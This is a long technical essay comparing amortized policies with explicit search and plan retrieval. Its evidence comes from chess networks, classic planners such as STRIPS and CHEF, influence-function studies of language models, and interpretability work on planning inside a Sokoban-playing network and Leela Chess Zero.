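The ChessBench program scores every legal move and plays the best one, which looks like a search that stops after one step. Miłosz and colleagues call it a "depth-one move selector". The version of the program determines whether it meets the four conditions for explicit search: a world model, several futures, an evaluation of each, and a choice based on the comparison.

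The main version gives the network the current position and the name of a move. The program around the network uses the rules of chess to list the legal moves, but it never works out the position that a move would lead to. It compares the network's scores for the moves, so the system fails the world model condition unless the network computes the resulting position internally.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that evaluates positions instead of moves. It applies each legal move, runs the network on the resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. This is an explicit search with a depth of one, because the program has an exact world model, generates about thirty futures, evaluates them and acts on the comparison. A third version outputs the move directly, in one forward pass, and meets none of the conditions for search.

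The classification makes little difference to playing strength. When Ruoss and colleagues trained all three versions on the same number of examples, the one that estimates the value of positions rated 264 points above the one that copies best moves. The one that estimates the value of moves rated 252 points above that same baseline. The 12-point difference is within the margin of error.

Leela gained 126 points when it scored the position after every possible move instead of following its policy, and AlphaZero gained 215. Increasing the search to 400 simulations added another 440 points for Leela and 478 for AlphaZero. These figures only roughly show how much a one-move search helps, because policy and value have different training targets. Still, comparing positions one move ahead cannot by itself show that a sacrifice pays off six moves later. If the program plays the sacrifice for the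 right reason, its value estimate must already reflect what follows, and that part of the planning is amortized.

The playing version of Chessformer, a newer network with 191 million parameters, reached a rating of 2374 from a single pass of its policy and 2466 when it scored every legal move, on a scale that Monroe and colleagues set by fixing the largest ChessBench network at 2299. Chessformer represents each of the 64 squares separately and adapts its connections between squares to the position, so it can treat squares along a rook's file or a bishop's diagonal as close together. The single pass took 7.6 billion arithmetic operations, against 427 billion per move for the ChessBench network. Searchless play has therefore become stronger since 2024 and needs much less computation. The full Leela engine was also more than 100 points stronger with the same Chessformer network than with an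 older one, so better amortization has improved search as well as competing with it.

### The argument over universal plans

AI researchers argued about precomputed answers long before these networks existed. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed that robots should use "universal plans", which specify an action for every situation the robot might meet. He argued that in an unpredictable environment, actions fail and other agents interfere, so a fixed sequence of steps soon stops fitting the situation, and the robot may not have time to plan again from scratch. He concluded that it should work out a complete table of responses before it acts, so that it always has an answer ready.

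In 1989 Matthew Ginsberg objected that such plans would be far too large. In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. A universal plan needs an action for every situation.
2. The number of situations grows exponentially. With n conditions that can each be true or false, there are 2^n of them.
3. Most ways of assigning actions to situations have no short description. Even with only two actions there are 2^(2^n) possible assignments, and descriptions of k bits can distinguish at most 2^k of them, so a typical assignment needs about 2^n bits.
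4. A universal plan for a realistic environment therefore won't fit in any machine, and the agent has to do some of its thinking when the situation arises.

With 20 conditions, a typical assignment takes about a million bits, which is easy to store. With 100 it takes about 10^30.

The counting in the third premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A typical assignment of actions to states is random, while a useful one follows from a goal and the rules of the environment. A* and the rules of Blocksworld fit on a page, and together they determine an action for every state from which the goal can be reached. That page is already a compact universal plan, but working out each action from it can take very long, so the difficulty is finding a description that is both short and fast to use.

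Some planning problems can be solved by a short, fast procedure that is always right, such as Gupta and Nau's procedure for Blocksworld. Bylander's result makes it very unlikely that such a procedure exists for planning in general.

Neural networks are not always right, but they can be compact. The ChessBench training data takes up 1.2 terabytes, while a network with 270 million parameters at four bytes each takes up about one gigabyte and also gives good answers for positions outside the data. The network is in effect an approximate universal plan for chess. It responds quickly, as Schoppers wanted, and size is no longer the main obstacle. The rest of Ginsberg's objection concerns the errors, and in particular whether they are concentrated in the unfamiliar situations for which Schoppers wanted universal plans.

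### Chess from unfamiliar positions

Chess960, or Fischer random chess, starts with the back-rank pieces shuffled. Apart from details of castling, the rules stay the same, so a search program can use the same world model. Ruoss and colleagues report that the smallest ChessBench network was rated 2054 against programs in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Chess960.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, studied where such a network fails. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's best move, after removing from ChessBench every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on the same colour of square. They then tested it on the removed kinds of position, on shuffled starting positions, and on artificial boards with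 up to 15 white knights. Unlike the ChessBench program, theirs had no outside list of legal moves, so the network could choose illegal ones.

| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
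| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network still made mostly legal moves on boards unlike anything in its training data, but its choice of moves got much worse. Part of that drop comes from the measure, because when many moves are equally good, the network can differ from Stockfish without making a mistake. On unusual puzzles, where usually only one move is good, it matched Stockfish 67.7 percent of the time, almost the same as the 70.5 percent on ordinary puzzles. The result on boards full of knights is harder to explain this way, since the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8 percent of the time.

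In the unusual puzzles, all the network's illegal moves involved moving a pinned piece, one that shields its own king from attack. Such a move follows the piece's normal pattern and is illegal only because the resulting position would leave the king in check. The error was rare, occurring in 4 of the 342 positions that contained a pinned piece.

In a tournament of full games against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. It came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. But against opponents on Lichess, it was rated 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also get worse in Chess960 because they can't use their memorized openings, while Stockfish searches as it does in ordinary chess. If so, the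 similar Lichess ratings don't show that the network adapted to Chess960, and the tournament is the better test.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to detect six concepts, such as control of the centre, in the largest ChessBench network. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on Chess960 positions, and the researchers conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns. They describe the fall as 10 to 20 percent, but their results show drops of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points. The probes may also have learned features specific to ordinary chess, and so missed concepts that the network still represents in Chess960. The losses in actual games are stronger evidence that the network's skill depends on familiar positions.

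### A searching teacher and a student that doesn't search

Even in familiar positions, copying a search may be the wrong aim for a player that won't search. Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that visit counts are a noisy guide to the move that gives a searchless player its best chance of winning. Suppose a sacrifice wins only if the player follows it with five exact moves. A searching player can find those moves as they are needed, so its visit counts may favour the sacrifice. A searchless player trained to copy the search may play the sacrifice, miss the third move and lose.

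The second reason is that the training games come from players who search. A student that doesn't search makes different mistakes, so it reaches positions its teacher seldom had to handle, and its training contains few examples of how to recover from them.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct both problems. They had the released Chessformer network play against itself without search for about 2,000 training steps, rewarding it for results. In their main method, a penalty kept the network from discarding moves that the original had rated highly. With one setting, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.85 to 94.87 percent and the rating rose by 11.7 points from a base of 2374. With another, the rating rose by 16.6 points. Both rating gains have a margin of error of 8.3 points, and they caution that picking the best of many settings inflates the result. The mismatch looks real, but correcting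 it this way recovered only a small part of the strength that search adds.

The new training mostly promoted moves that the original network had nearly chosen. In 71 percent of the positions that the original got wrong, it had ranked the right move second, and the retrained networks corrected 29 percent of these. Where it had ranked the right move sixth or lower, they corrected none. Self-play could reinforce only moves that the network still tried, so the network could not learn a good move that the original had almost ruled out. AlphaZero's search avoids this problem because its bonus for neglected moves grows until the search tries them.

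For comparison, Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network directly on puzzle solutions. It solved 96.8 percent of the test puzzles, more than any of their other versions, but its rating fell by 258 points. The network had learned from the puzzles to find winning tactics where they exist, and most positions in a real game have none.

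## Retrieved plan templates

Some programs store whole solutions as separate records, which a trained network doesn't do with the solutions it learned from. To solve a new problem, these programs look up the solution to a similar one and change the parts that don't fit. Researchers have built such programs since the early 1970s, and their designs show what retrieval involves and where it becomes difficult. Language models are harder to describe in these terms because nobody gave them a library of plans.

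### Macro-operators and skeletal plans

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, added a memory to STRIPS, the planning program of a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In one example, the robot is in room R1, a box is in R2, door D1 connects the two rooms, and the goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS works backward. Pushing the box through a door into R1 would achieve the goal, but the robot must first be in the room with the box. This gives a plan of two steps:

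1. Go through D1 from R1 to R2.
2. Push BOX1 through D1 from R2 to R1.

To make the plan reusable, the program replaces the names of particular rooms, doors and boxes with parameters. The result is a macro-operator, which STRIPS can use in later plans as if it were a single action. The choice of parameters affects how widely the macro applies. R1 is both the robot's starting room and the box's final room, but the preconditions don't require these to be the same. With separate parameters for the two rooms and for the two doors, the macro also covers walking from one room to a second and pushing a box from there into a third.

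Fikes and colleagues store the plan in a "triangle table", which records the facts each step relies on and whether they come from the initial state or from an earlier step. The program can use the table to work out what must be true for the rest of the plan to succeed from any given step. If the robot is already in R2, it can skip the first step. The table also helps when something unexpected happens during execution. In an imagined case, the robot is supposed to push a box under a window, climb on it and close the window, but another box is already there. The supervising program, PLANEX, identifies the second box as serving the same purpose and continues.

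STRIPS still searches when it has macros, but a single step can cover several actions. If ten actions are available at every point, there are a million possible sequences of six actions. A macro that covers four of the six shortens the plan to three steps, and with eleven choices at each step there are only 1,331 sequences. But a library of a thousand macros would raise the number of three-step sequences to about a billion, so storing every solution can make planning slower.

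A skeletal plan leaves some of its steps open as well as the objects, whereas a macro-operator leaves only the objects open. *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) defines a plan skeleton as a sequence of actions and wildcards, where each wildcard stands for any sequence of actions, including an empty one. In Blocksworld, the skeleton "wildcard, C onto D, B onto C, A onto B" works from any starting arrangement if the planner can fill the wildcard with moves that uncover all four blocks and leave D on the table.

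### CHEF cooks beef and broccoli

Hammond's *CHEF* describes a 1980s program that plans Chinese recipes using a memory of earlier successes, failures and repairs, an approach called case-based planning. One of its tasks was to plan a beef and broccoli stir-fry, for which it had no recipe.

CHEF first looks for a recipe that meets as many of the goals as possible. In an example from CogSci Summaries, a website that condenses research in cognitive science, the goal is a dish with beef and broccoli, and the candidates are stir-fried beef with green beans and stir-fried broccoli with tofu. Each has one of the two ingredients, so CHEF compares how much work it would take to add the other. It chooses the beef recipe, replaces the green beans with broccoli, and adds a step to chop the broccoli.

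CHEF then runs the new recipe in a simulation, and the broccoli comes out soggy. It traces the problem to the liquid that the beef gives off as it fries in the same pan. This is an example of a general kind of failure, in which a side effect of one step spoils a condition that a simultaneous step depends on. CHEF's memory holds several repair strategies for this kind of failure, including separating the steps. The repaired recipe fries the beef and the broccoli separately and combines them at the end.

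Finally, CHEF stores the recipe under the goals it satisfies and the problem it avoids. It also stores the failure under the features that predict it, here meat and a crisp vegetable in the same stir-fry. When someone later asks for chicken and snow peas, CHEF predicts soggy vegetables from those features before it starts, and it can look for a recipe that already avoids the problem.

CHEF uses its simulator, a world model, to test and repair one recipe at a time, so it doesn't search explicitly over several possible futures. Without the simulator, it would have returned the soggy version, because nothing in the beef and green bean recipe indicates that broccoli would be a problem. Substituting an ingredient is easy, but the new one can interact with the other steps in ways the stored plan doesn't record.

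### Adapting a plan in the worst case

Nebel and Koehler proved that, in the worst case, changing an old plan takes no less work than making a new one, even when the old and new problems differ in only one goal condition.

The proof uses adaptation to plan from scratch. It starts with no goals, for which the empty plan is a solution. It then adds the goal conditions one at a time, adapting the current plan to achieve each new condition along with the earlier ones. A problem with 20 goal conditions therefore takes 20 adaptations. If each adaptation were always fast, planning in general would be fast too, which Bylander's result makes very unlikely.

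Trying to keep as much of the old plan as possible can make the problem harder than planning from scratch. Nebel and Koehler show this with a problem built from a logical formula. For each variable, the initial state contains two facts, "may be true" and "may be false", and the old plan deletes each fact in a separate step. The new goal requires the remaining facts to satisfy every part of the formula. A planner starting from scratch leaves out all the deleting steps, so every fact remains and the goal is easy to reach. But a planner that may drop only one deleting step per variable has to choose which fact to keep, and finding the right choices means solving the formula, which is NP-complete.

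The system also has to find a suitable plan to adapt. To compare a stored plan with a new problem, it must match the old objects to the new ones, and eight blocks can be paired with eight others in 40,320 ways. Nebel and Koehler prove that finding the best match is NP-hard, even for Blocksworld problems whose goals have several towers, where finding a valid plan is easy. Searching for the best stored plan can therefore take longer than making a new one.

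Experiments with two plan-reuse systems, SPA and MRL, gave mixed results. SPA adapted stored plans to problems with eight blocks. When all the blocks started on the table in both the old and new problems, adapting a plan never took longer than planning from scratch. When some blocks started in stacks, it sometimes took more than five times as long. MRL always lost time by reusing plans in Blocksworld, but saved time on tasks such as reading and saving email. Email tasks involve few objects, and a message can't be confused with a mailbox, so matching was quick.

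These theorems rule out a guaranteed speedup on every problem, but they give little information about how often reuse helps in practice. That depends on whether similar problems have similar plans. Nebel and Koehler give the example of manufacturing, where engineers save a lot of time by adapting the production plan of a similar product. Cooking is often like this too. By contrast, a small change to a train timetable can break a connection and force a traveller onto an entirely different route. The number of details two problems share is therefore a poor guide to whether the old plan will be useful.

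### Approximate retrieval

CHEF has a memory that a programmer can open and read. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that language models also answer from memory, but reconstruct its contents instead of looking them up. He calls this "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model produces a likely continuation of the prompt one word at a time, so it can't guarantee an accurate copy even of a text it saw in training.

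On this account, the model retrieves regularities about which words tend to follow which contexts. These regularities come from many texts, so the model mixes them. Suppose one training text describes moving a red block off a blue one and onto the table, and another describes putting an orange block on a green one. Asked to get the orange block onto the blue one while the red block is in the way, a model could combine the two by moving the red block to the table and then putting the orange block on the blue one. Each step resembles something in the training data, though nobody wrote the whole plan.

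This plan is valid because the first move uncovers the blue block, which the second move requires. If a yellow block sits on the orange one, the same combination is illegal. A model that only joins familiar pieces would still produce it, while a model that keeps track of which blocks are covered would move the yellow block first. Kambhampati distinguishes having planning knowledge, such as the effects of actions, general recipes and past cases, from assembling that knowledge into a plan that works when its parts interact. He thinks language models are good at supplying the knowledge, and that many claims that they can plan rest on confusing it with an executable plan. For example, a wedding outline can look complete to a reader who doesn't have to check whether the caterer can get into the hall before the ceremony.

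Kambhampati's slides for a 2024 talk, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, report an experiment in which the prompt contained the template. It used ReAct, a prompting method that has a language model alternate written thoughts with actions, on simulated household tasks such as heating or cleaning an object. With solved examples of the same kind of task, the instruct version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 succeeded 54 percent of the time. Replacing the object names with synonyms lowered this only to 47 percent, but when all the examples came from a different kind of task, the success rate fell to 5.2 percent. This is roughly what you would expect from a system that can fill in a template but can't make a new one. Another version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was worse at filling in the template, and the synonyms alone lowered its success rate from 25 to 1.6 percent. Both models are now several generations old, so the results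 are weak evidence about current systems, but the experiment does test changes to a template's contents separately from changes to the template itself.

But "approximate retrieval" is a broad term. Kambhampati describes language models as n-gram models, which predict a word from the n − 1 words before it, and puts n at about 3,001 for GPT-3.5. If such a model were a table with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would need a row for each of about 10^14,000 possible contexts. Almost every long prompt is new, so it would match no row in a table of past contexts. The model must therefore treat new contexts as similar to old ones, but the word "approximate" doesn't specify how. The model could match surface wording or use a learned procedure that works for all problems of a kind.

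Kambhampati also considers fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task) a way of turning planning into retrieval. In his slides, he treats training a model on a trillion solved Blocksworld problems as interchangeable with storing the solutions in a searchable database. They are equivalent for his argument because neither system would search for a plan when asked. They can still behave differently on new problems. A database can only return solutions it contains, while the ChessBench networks also solved puzzles that weren't in their training data. In Kambhampati's own test, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on 1,000 Blocksworld problems solved only 122 of 600 new ones, though its data set was tiny compared with a trillion problems.

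### Template, policy and method

A plan template covers only the problems that fit its slots, and a retrieval program can report when no template fits. An amortized policy produces an answer for every state. For example, the chess network still produced moves on boards full of knights, and most of them were legal but few were good.

A template commits the system to a sequence of steps that may stop working halfway through, whereas a policy chooses again at each state. The policy can therefore recover when something goes wrong, but it can also fail to follow through on a plan, as the ChessBench network did in winning positions.

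It's possible to turn templates into a policy, however. A blog post that takes its title, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, from the 1972 paper explains how Moose, a planning program presented in 2026, does this. It starts with a successful plan and works backward to find the conditions under which each remaining part of the plan would succeed. For a goal g and an action a that doesn't undo any part of g, the conditions needed before a are

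regr(g, a) = (g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

The condition that must hold before an action is the goal, minus whatever the action achieves, plus whatever the action requires. For example, a robot in the kitchen has to take a toy dog from the bedroom to the park. Its plan is to go to the bedroom, pick up the dog, go to the park and put the dog down. Before putting the dog down, the robot must be in the park holding it. Before going to the park, it must be in the bedroom holding the dog. Before picking up the dog, it must be in the bedroom with the dog and have a free gripper.

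Moose then replaces the dog and the places with variables. Under one resulting rule, a robot holding an object that belongs elsewhere goes there and puts it down. For each new state, the program checks its rules in order and carries out the first one that applies. Each rule is a template with conditions for its use, and a set of rules that covers every state from which the goal can be reached is a policy. The post reports that, in tests by Moose's authors, the program solved more problems than leading planners and did so faster.

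Abstraction can also make templates more general. In the four-block example, if the goal specifies the position of every block, there are 73 × 73 = 5,329 combinations of starting arrangement and goal. The five-move plan as written works for 4 of them. With slots in place of the four block names, it works for 96, because any of the 24 possible towers can be the goal. "Put everything on the table, then build" works for all 5,329, and for any other number of blocks.

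The abstract version contains much less of the answer than the five-move plan does. To use it, a system has to find which blocks are uncovered, keep track of them as they move, and work out the building order from the goal. The Blocksworld instruction is a general method, like long division, which a pupil can remember but must still apply to the given numbers to get the quotient. Even if a system retrieved the method, it still has to compute the plan for the particular problem.

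Kambhampati points out in his slides that general advice is easier for people to write but leaves more work for the model. His group tested this with several versions of the table method in the prompt, each more specific than the last. In the most specific version, all the blocks started on the table and the goal was always a tower in alphabetical order. The models solved all 12 of these stacking problems, and in a related test they took apart 59 of 60 towers. He considers these results unsurprising because language models are good at imitating patterns. With less specific advice, performance didn't carry over well to larger problems, so having the method was not enough for these models to apply it reliably.

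A general method is still limited to its own kind of problem. This method fails when the table has room for only three stacks, however well a system carries out the steps.

### What language models draw from their training data

If language models retrieved finished answers, the training documents that most influence an answer should often contain it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as how tall the highest mountain is, and 40 simple math problems. The math problems involved doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line between two points, or solving a linear equation for x.

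The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it from the training data, train the model again, and compare the answers. That's far too expensive, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect with an influence function:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here x is a document, θ the model's weights, L the training loss on the document, and f the log-probability of the model's answer. The term −H⁻¹∇L(x, θ) estimates how the weights would shift if the document counted slightly more in training. H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, so the same gradient moves the weights less in directions where the loss curves more sharply. Multiplying by ∇f(θ) gives the effect of that shift on the answer's log-probability. In a separate check on fine-tuning data, removing high-scoring documents and retraining lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number at random.

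They scored 5 million documents, containing about 2.5 billion tokens, and looked at the 500 most influential ones for each question.

| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical problems with the answer in the top 500 | 2 problems | None |
| Slope problems with a method for calculating slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

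The researchers searched part of the sample for answers to the individual steps of 20 arithmetic problems. They found documents with such answers for 13 of the problems, but these documents weren't among the most influential. Documents that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with other slope problems that used different numbers. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap. To check whether similar wording explained the pattern, the researchers tried questions that looked like the mathematical problems but needed no reasoning, and most of the correlation disappeared.

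Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models solve these problems by drawing on procedures shown in many documents, an approach unlike retrieval. Their evidence counts against retrieving finished answers, but it is weaker evidence against templates, because the slope formula, (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1), is itself a template with four slots. A model that remembered the formula and filled in the numbers would depend on documents that explain it, and so would a model that understood slopes more flexibly.

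The study also covered only a small part of the training data. The models might depend on rare documents that the sample missed, which would make the influential documents in the sample less important. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant and the correlations were strong. They also left out the fine-tuning data, and their estimate ignored the attention layers, which move information between words and may contribute to the reasoning. One result conflicts with the simplest version of their account. In the larger model, the top documents accounted for slightly more of the total influence for mathematical problems than for factual questions, although a method learned from many sources might be expected to spread influence more widely. They note that this difference could be noise.

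In later experiments, researchers instead chose the training data and measured what a model gained from it. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes training networks on sequences generated by simple algorithms and then fine-tuning them on other tasks. Different kinds of sequence improved different reasoning skills, and the researchers looked for the parts of the network responsible for the improvement. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) extends the approach to larger models, which were trained briefly on such abstract data before ordinary training on language, code or mathematics. The models then learned better from the ordinary data in several of these areas.

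These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than influence scores, because the researchers changed the training data and trained the models on it. They also make it unlikely that the models improved by retrieving stored answers, since a sequence produced by an abstract algorithm contains no facts about the world and no worked solutions to problems in ordinary language. The models must have learned something more general, such as how to copy, order or keep track of items. A model would need abilities like these both to fill the slots of a template correctly and to compare several possible plans.

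## Look-ahead inside game-playing networks

A trained network could carry out something like a search in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, even without a separate search program. Researchers have looked for this in a network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban from rewards alone, and in Leela Chess Zero's networks with their search program switched off.

### A network that learned Sokoban

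In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Like Bylander's planning problems, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete in general.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. Its activations form a grid matching the level, with a list of numbers for each square. The best-studied version passes these activations through three layers three times before each move. It keeps them for the next move, so a computation can continue while the player walks. In training, the network received a reward for each box on a target and for finishing the level, and a small penalty for each step. It was not given the rules of the game or trained on the output of a search program,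 so its planning is amortized only in the broad sense.

The network behaves as if it plans. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a copy of the network and held it at the starting position for six extra steps before letting it move, which raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. Extra time helps a network that searches, but it could also help one that slowly applies rules of thumb. Researchers had to look at the activations to find out which was happening.

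### Reading a plan and changing it

Researchers can read activations with probes, like those that Lomasov and colleagues trained on the largest ChessBench network. A linear probe computes a score for each possible answer k,

l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations at one place in the network and w_k is a list of learned weights. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Such a simple probe can't work out much by itself, so if it predicts well, the activations probably already contain the information.

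Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The probes can also predict that either event will never happen. Each probe reads only the network's 32 activations at that square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes that read the level itself, so the network must have computed much of the answer. On the grid, the predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets.

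A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To rule this out, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes too, which is called a causal intervention. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with weights from untrained probes.

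| Layer changed | Player takes long route | Same, untrained probe | Box takes long route | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan therefore affects what the network does, at least in levels built for the test. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on difficult levels from a standard collection. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the network pushed it the new way 49 percent of the time. In many of the failures, the new push would have trapped the box. When they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious trap, the rate was 82.5 percent. Changing the player's planned direction worked only 7 percent of the time on average, which suggests the network plans mainly in terms of boxes.

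The plan also reaches a long way ahead. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90 percent of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

### Pacing

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces the reward. They suspected that the circling gave the network more time to compute its plan, and several experiments support this.

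Most of the circles begin within the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push does the most damage. The plan is worse than usual when a circle begins. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted moves that are right with the share of actual moves the probe predicts, was 51 percent at the start of circles and 68 percent at comparable moments elsewhere. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and 0.60 otherwise. Making the player stand still for the first six steps of a level removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the player's next 30 moves stayed the same in at least 60 percent of levels.

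Some versions of the network received a smaller penalty during training for standing still than for walking. These versions replaced many of their circling steps with standing still, as you would expect if the network circled to gain time.

The extra time prevents greedy mistakes. The network solved some levels only when it had six extra steps. Without those steps, it pushed the first box on these levels onto a target about four steps too early, which risked blocking the way for the other boxes.

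### How the network builds a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plan to individual parts of the network. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the level. In a channel for "right", a high number on a square means that the plan includes pushing a box on that square to the right. They classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. Erasing what these had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent.

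Because the plan sits in particular channels, the researchers could read from the network's weights how it grows:

1. The network marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Learned weights extend each piece a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
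3. Walls produce negative numbers. These spread back along a path that has run into a wall and erase it, which lets another path grow.
4. If channels for different directions are active on the same square, they suppress one another until the strongest one is left.

The researchers tested the erasing step on a level where the path from the target first runs into a dead end. Normally the network drops that path and finds another. When they made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the network kept the path and planned to push the box through the wall.

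A test of the last step used a level with two equally good routes for a box, down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared in the activations at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the connections between the two directions were cut, both routes stayed active.

### A race between paths

This mechanism comes close to explicit search. The weights contain part of a world model: they encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right and that a wall prevents this, but they don't produce the whole board that follows a push. The network also represents more than one possible future, though these are alternative routes for a box and may be incomplete. The route the network selects affects what the player does.

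Evaluation is the least certain of the four conditions. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network forms an obvious route, drops it and finds a longer one that works, but only as qualitative evidence. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to find a value for each plan, but it did not find one. They also found that the levels where extra time helped were not the ones where A* had to expand more states. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value.

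The 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues finds that the strength of the path activations acts something like a value. Targets strengthen a path, walls weaken it, and the network follows the strongest path. But the strength doesn't measure a path's length, even though every step reduces the reward. The network usually follows short routes because they grow at the same speed as long ones and so connect sooner.

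To show this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes in its activations. The complete routes would be 13 and 7 squares long, and each was missing two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. A search that compared the total lengths of the routes would choose the shorter one in both cases.

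Taufeeque and colleagues call the Sokoban-playing network a mesa-optimizer, which would mean that it searches using an objective of its own. That seems generous. The activations do represent whether a path leads to a target, which is most of what matters in Sokoban. But the network's preference for short solutions comes from the speed at which paths grow, and the objective that the researchers found doesn't include it.

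The network behaves differently from a programmed search on larger levels. It trained on 10-by-10 grids, including the outer wall, and its last layers accept only that size. With those layers replaced, it also solved some levels three to four times larger in area. On simple zigzag corridors, it solved grids up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, no matter how much extra time it had. The path activations fade as a path gets longer, so a long plan disappears before it connects. A* has no such limit and would only need more time and memory.

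Multiplying the weights that maintain the path by 1.2 let the network solve corridors up to 25 by 25. With larger factors, the plan sometimes got stuck on a wrong path and the activations became chaotic. The method for extending a path is thus general, but training tuned its strength to small levels.

The same kinds of channels and connections appeared in four more copies of the network trained from different random starting weights. Some of the network's behaviour remains unexplained, including what determines when it switches from one box to another. DRC's design suits this game unusually well, because its activations form a grid like the level and it repeats the same computation on every square.

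### The third move in chess

The Leela networks, by contrast, choose a move in a single forward pass, without repeating layers or carrying anything over from earlier moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a version with 15 layers. That version learned from the results of searches by an earlier Leela, so it is amortized in the narrow sense too. It keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about a particular square.

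Many chess positions don't require looking ahead, so Jenner and colleagues filtered a set of 900,000 puzzles. They removed puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough to solve these, and puzzles that the full network got wrong, because they wouldn't know which line of play to look for inside it. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network plays the knight move because it has found the checkmate, it should have information about h4 before any piece has moved.

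They tested this with activation patching, which takes three steps:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives the correct move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed, on which it prefers a different move.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board, then let the remaining layers continue as usual.

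If the probability of the correct move falls sharply, the replaced activations held information that the network needed. To focus the test on abilities that the weaker network lacked, the researchers chose alterations that changed the full network's answer but hardly affected the weaker one.

They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50 percent into 13 percent. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would turn 50 percent into 37 percent.

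They also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. An attention head is a part of a layer that copies information between squares, with a weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. One head in layer 12 often copies from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the weight for that pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

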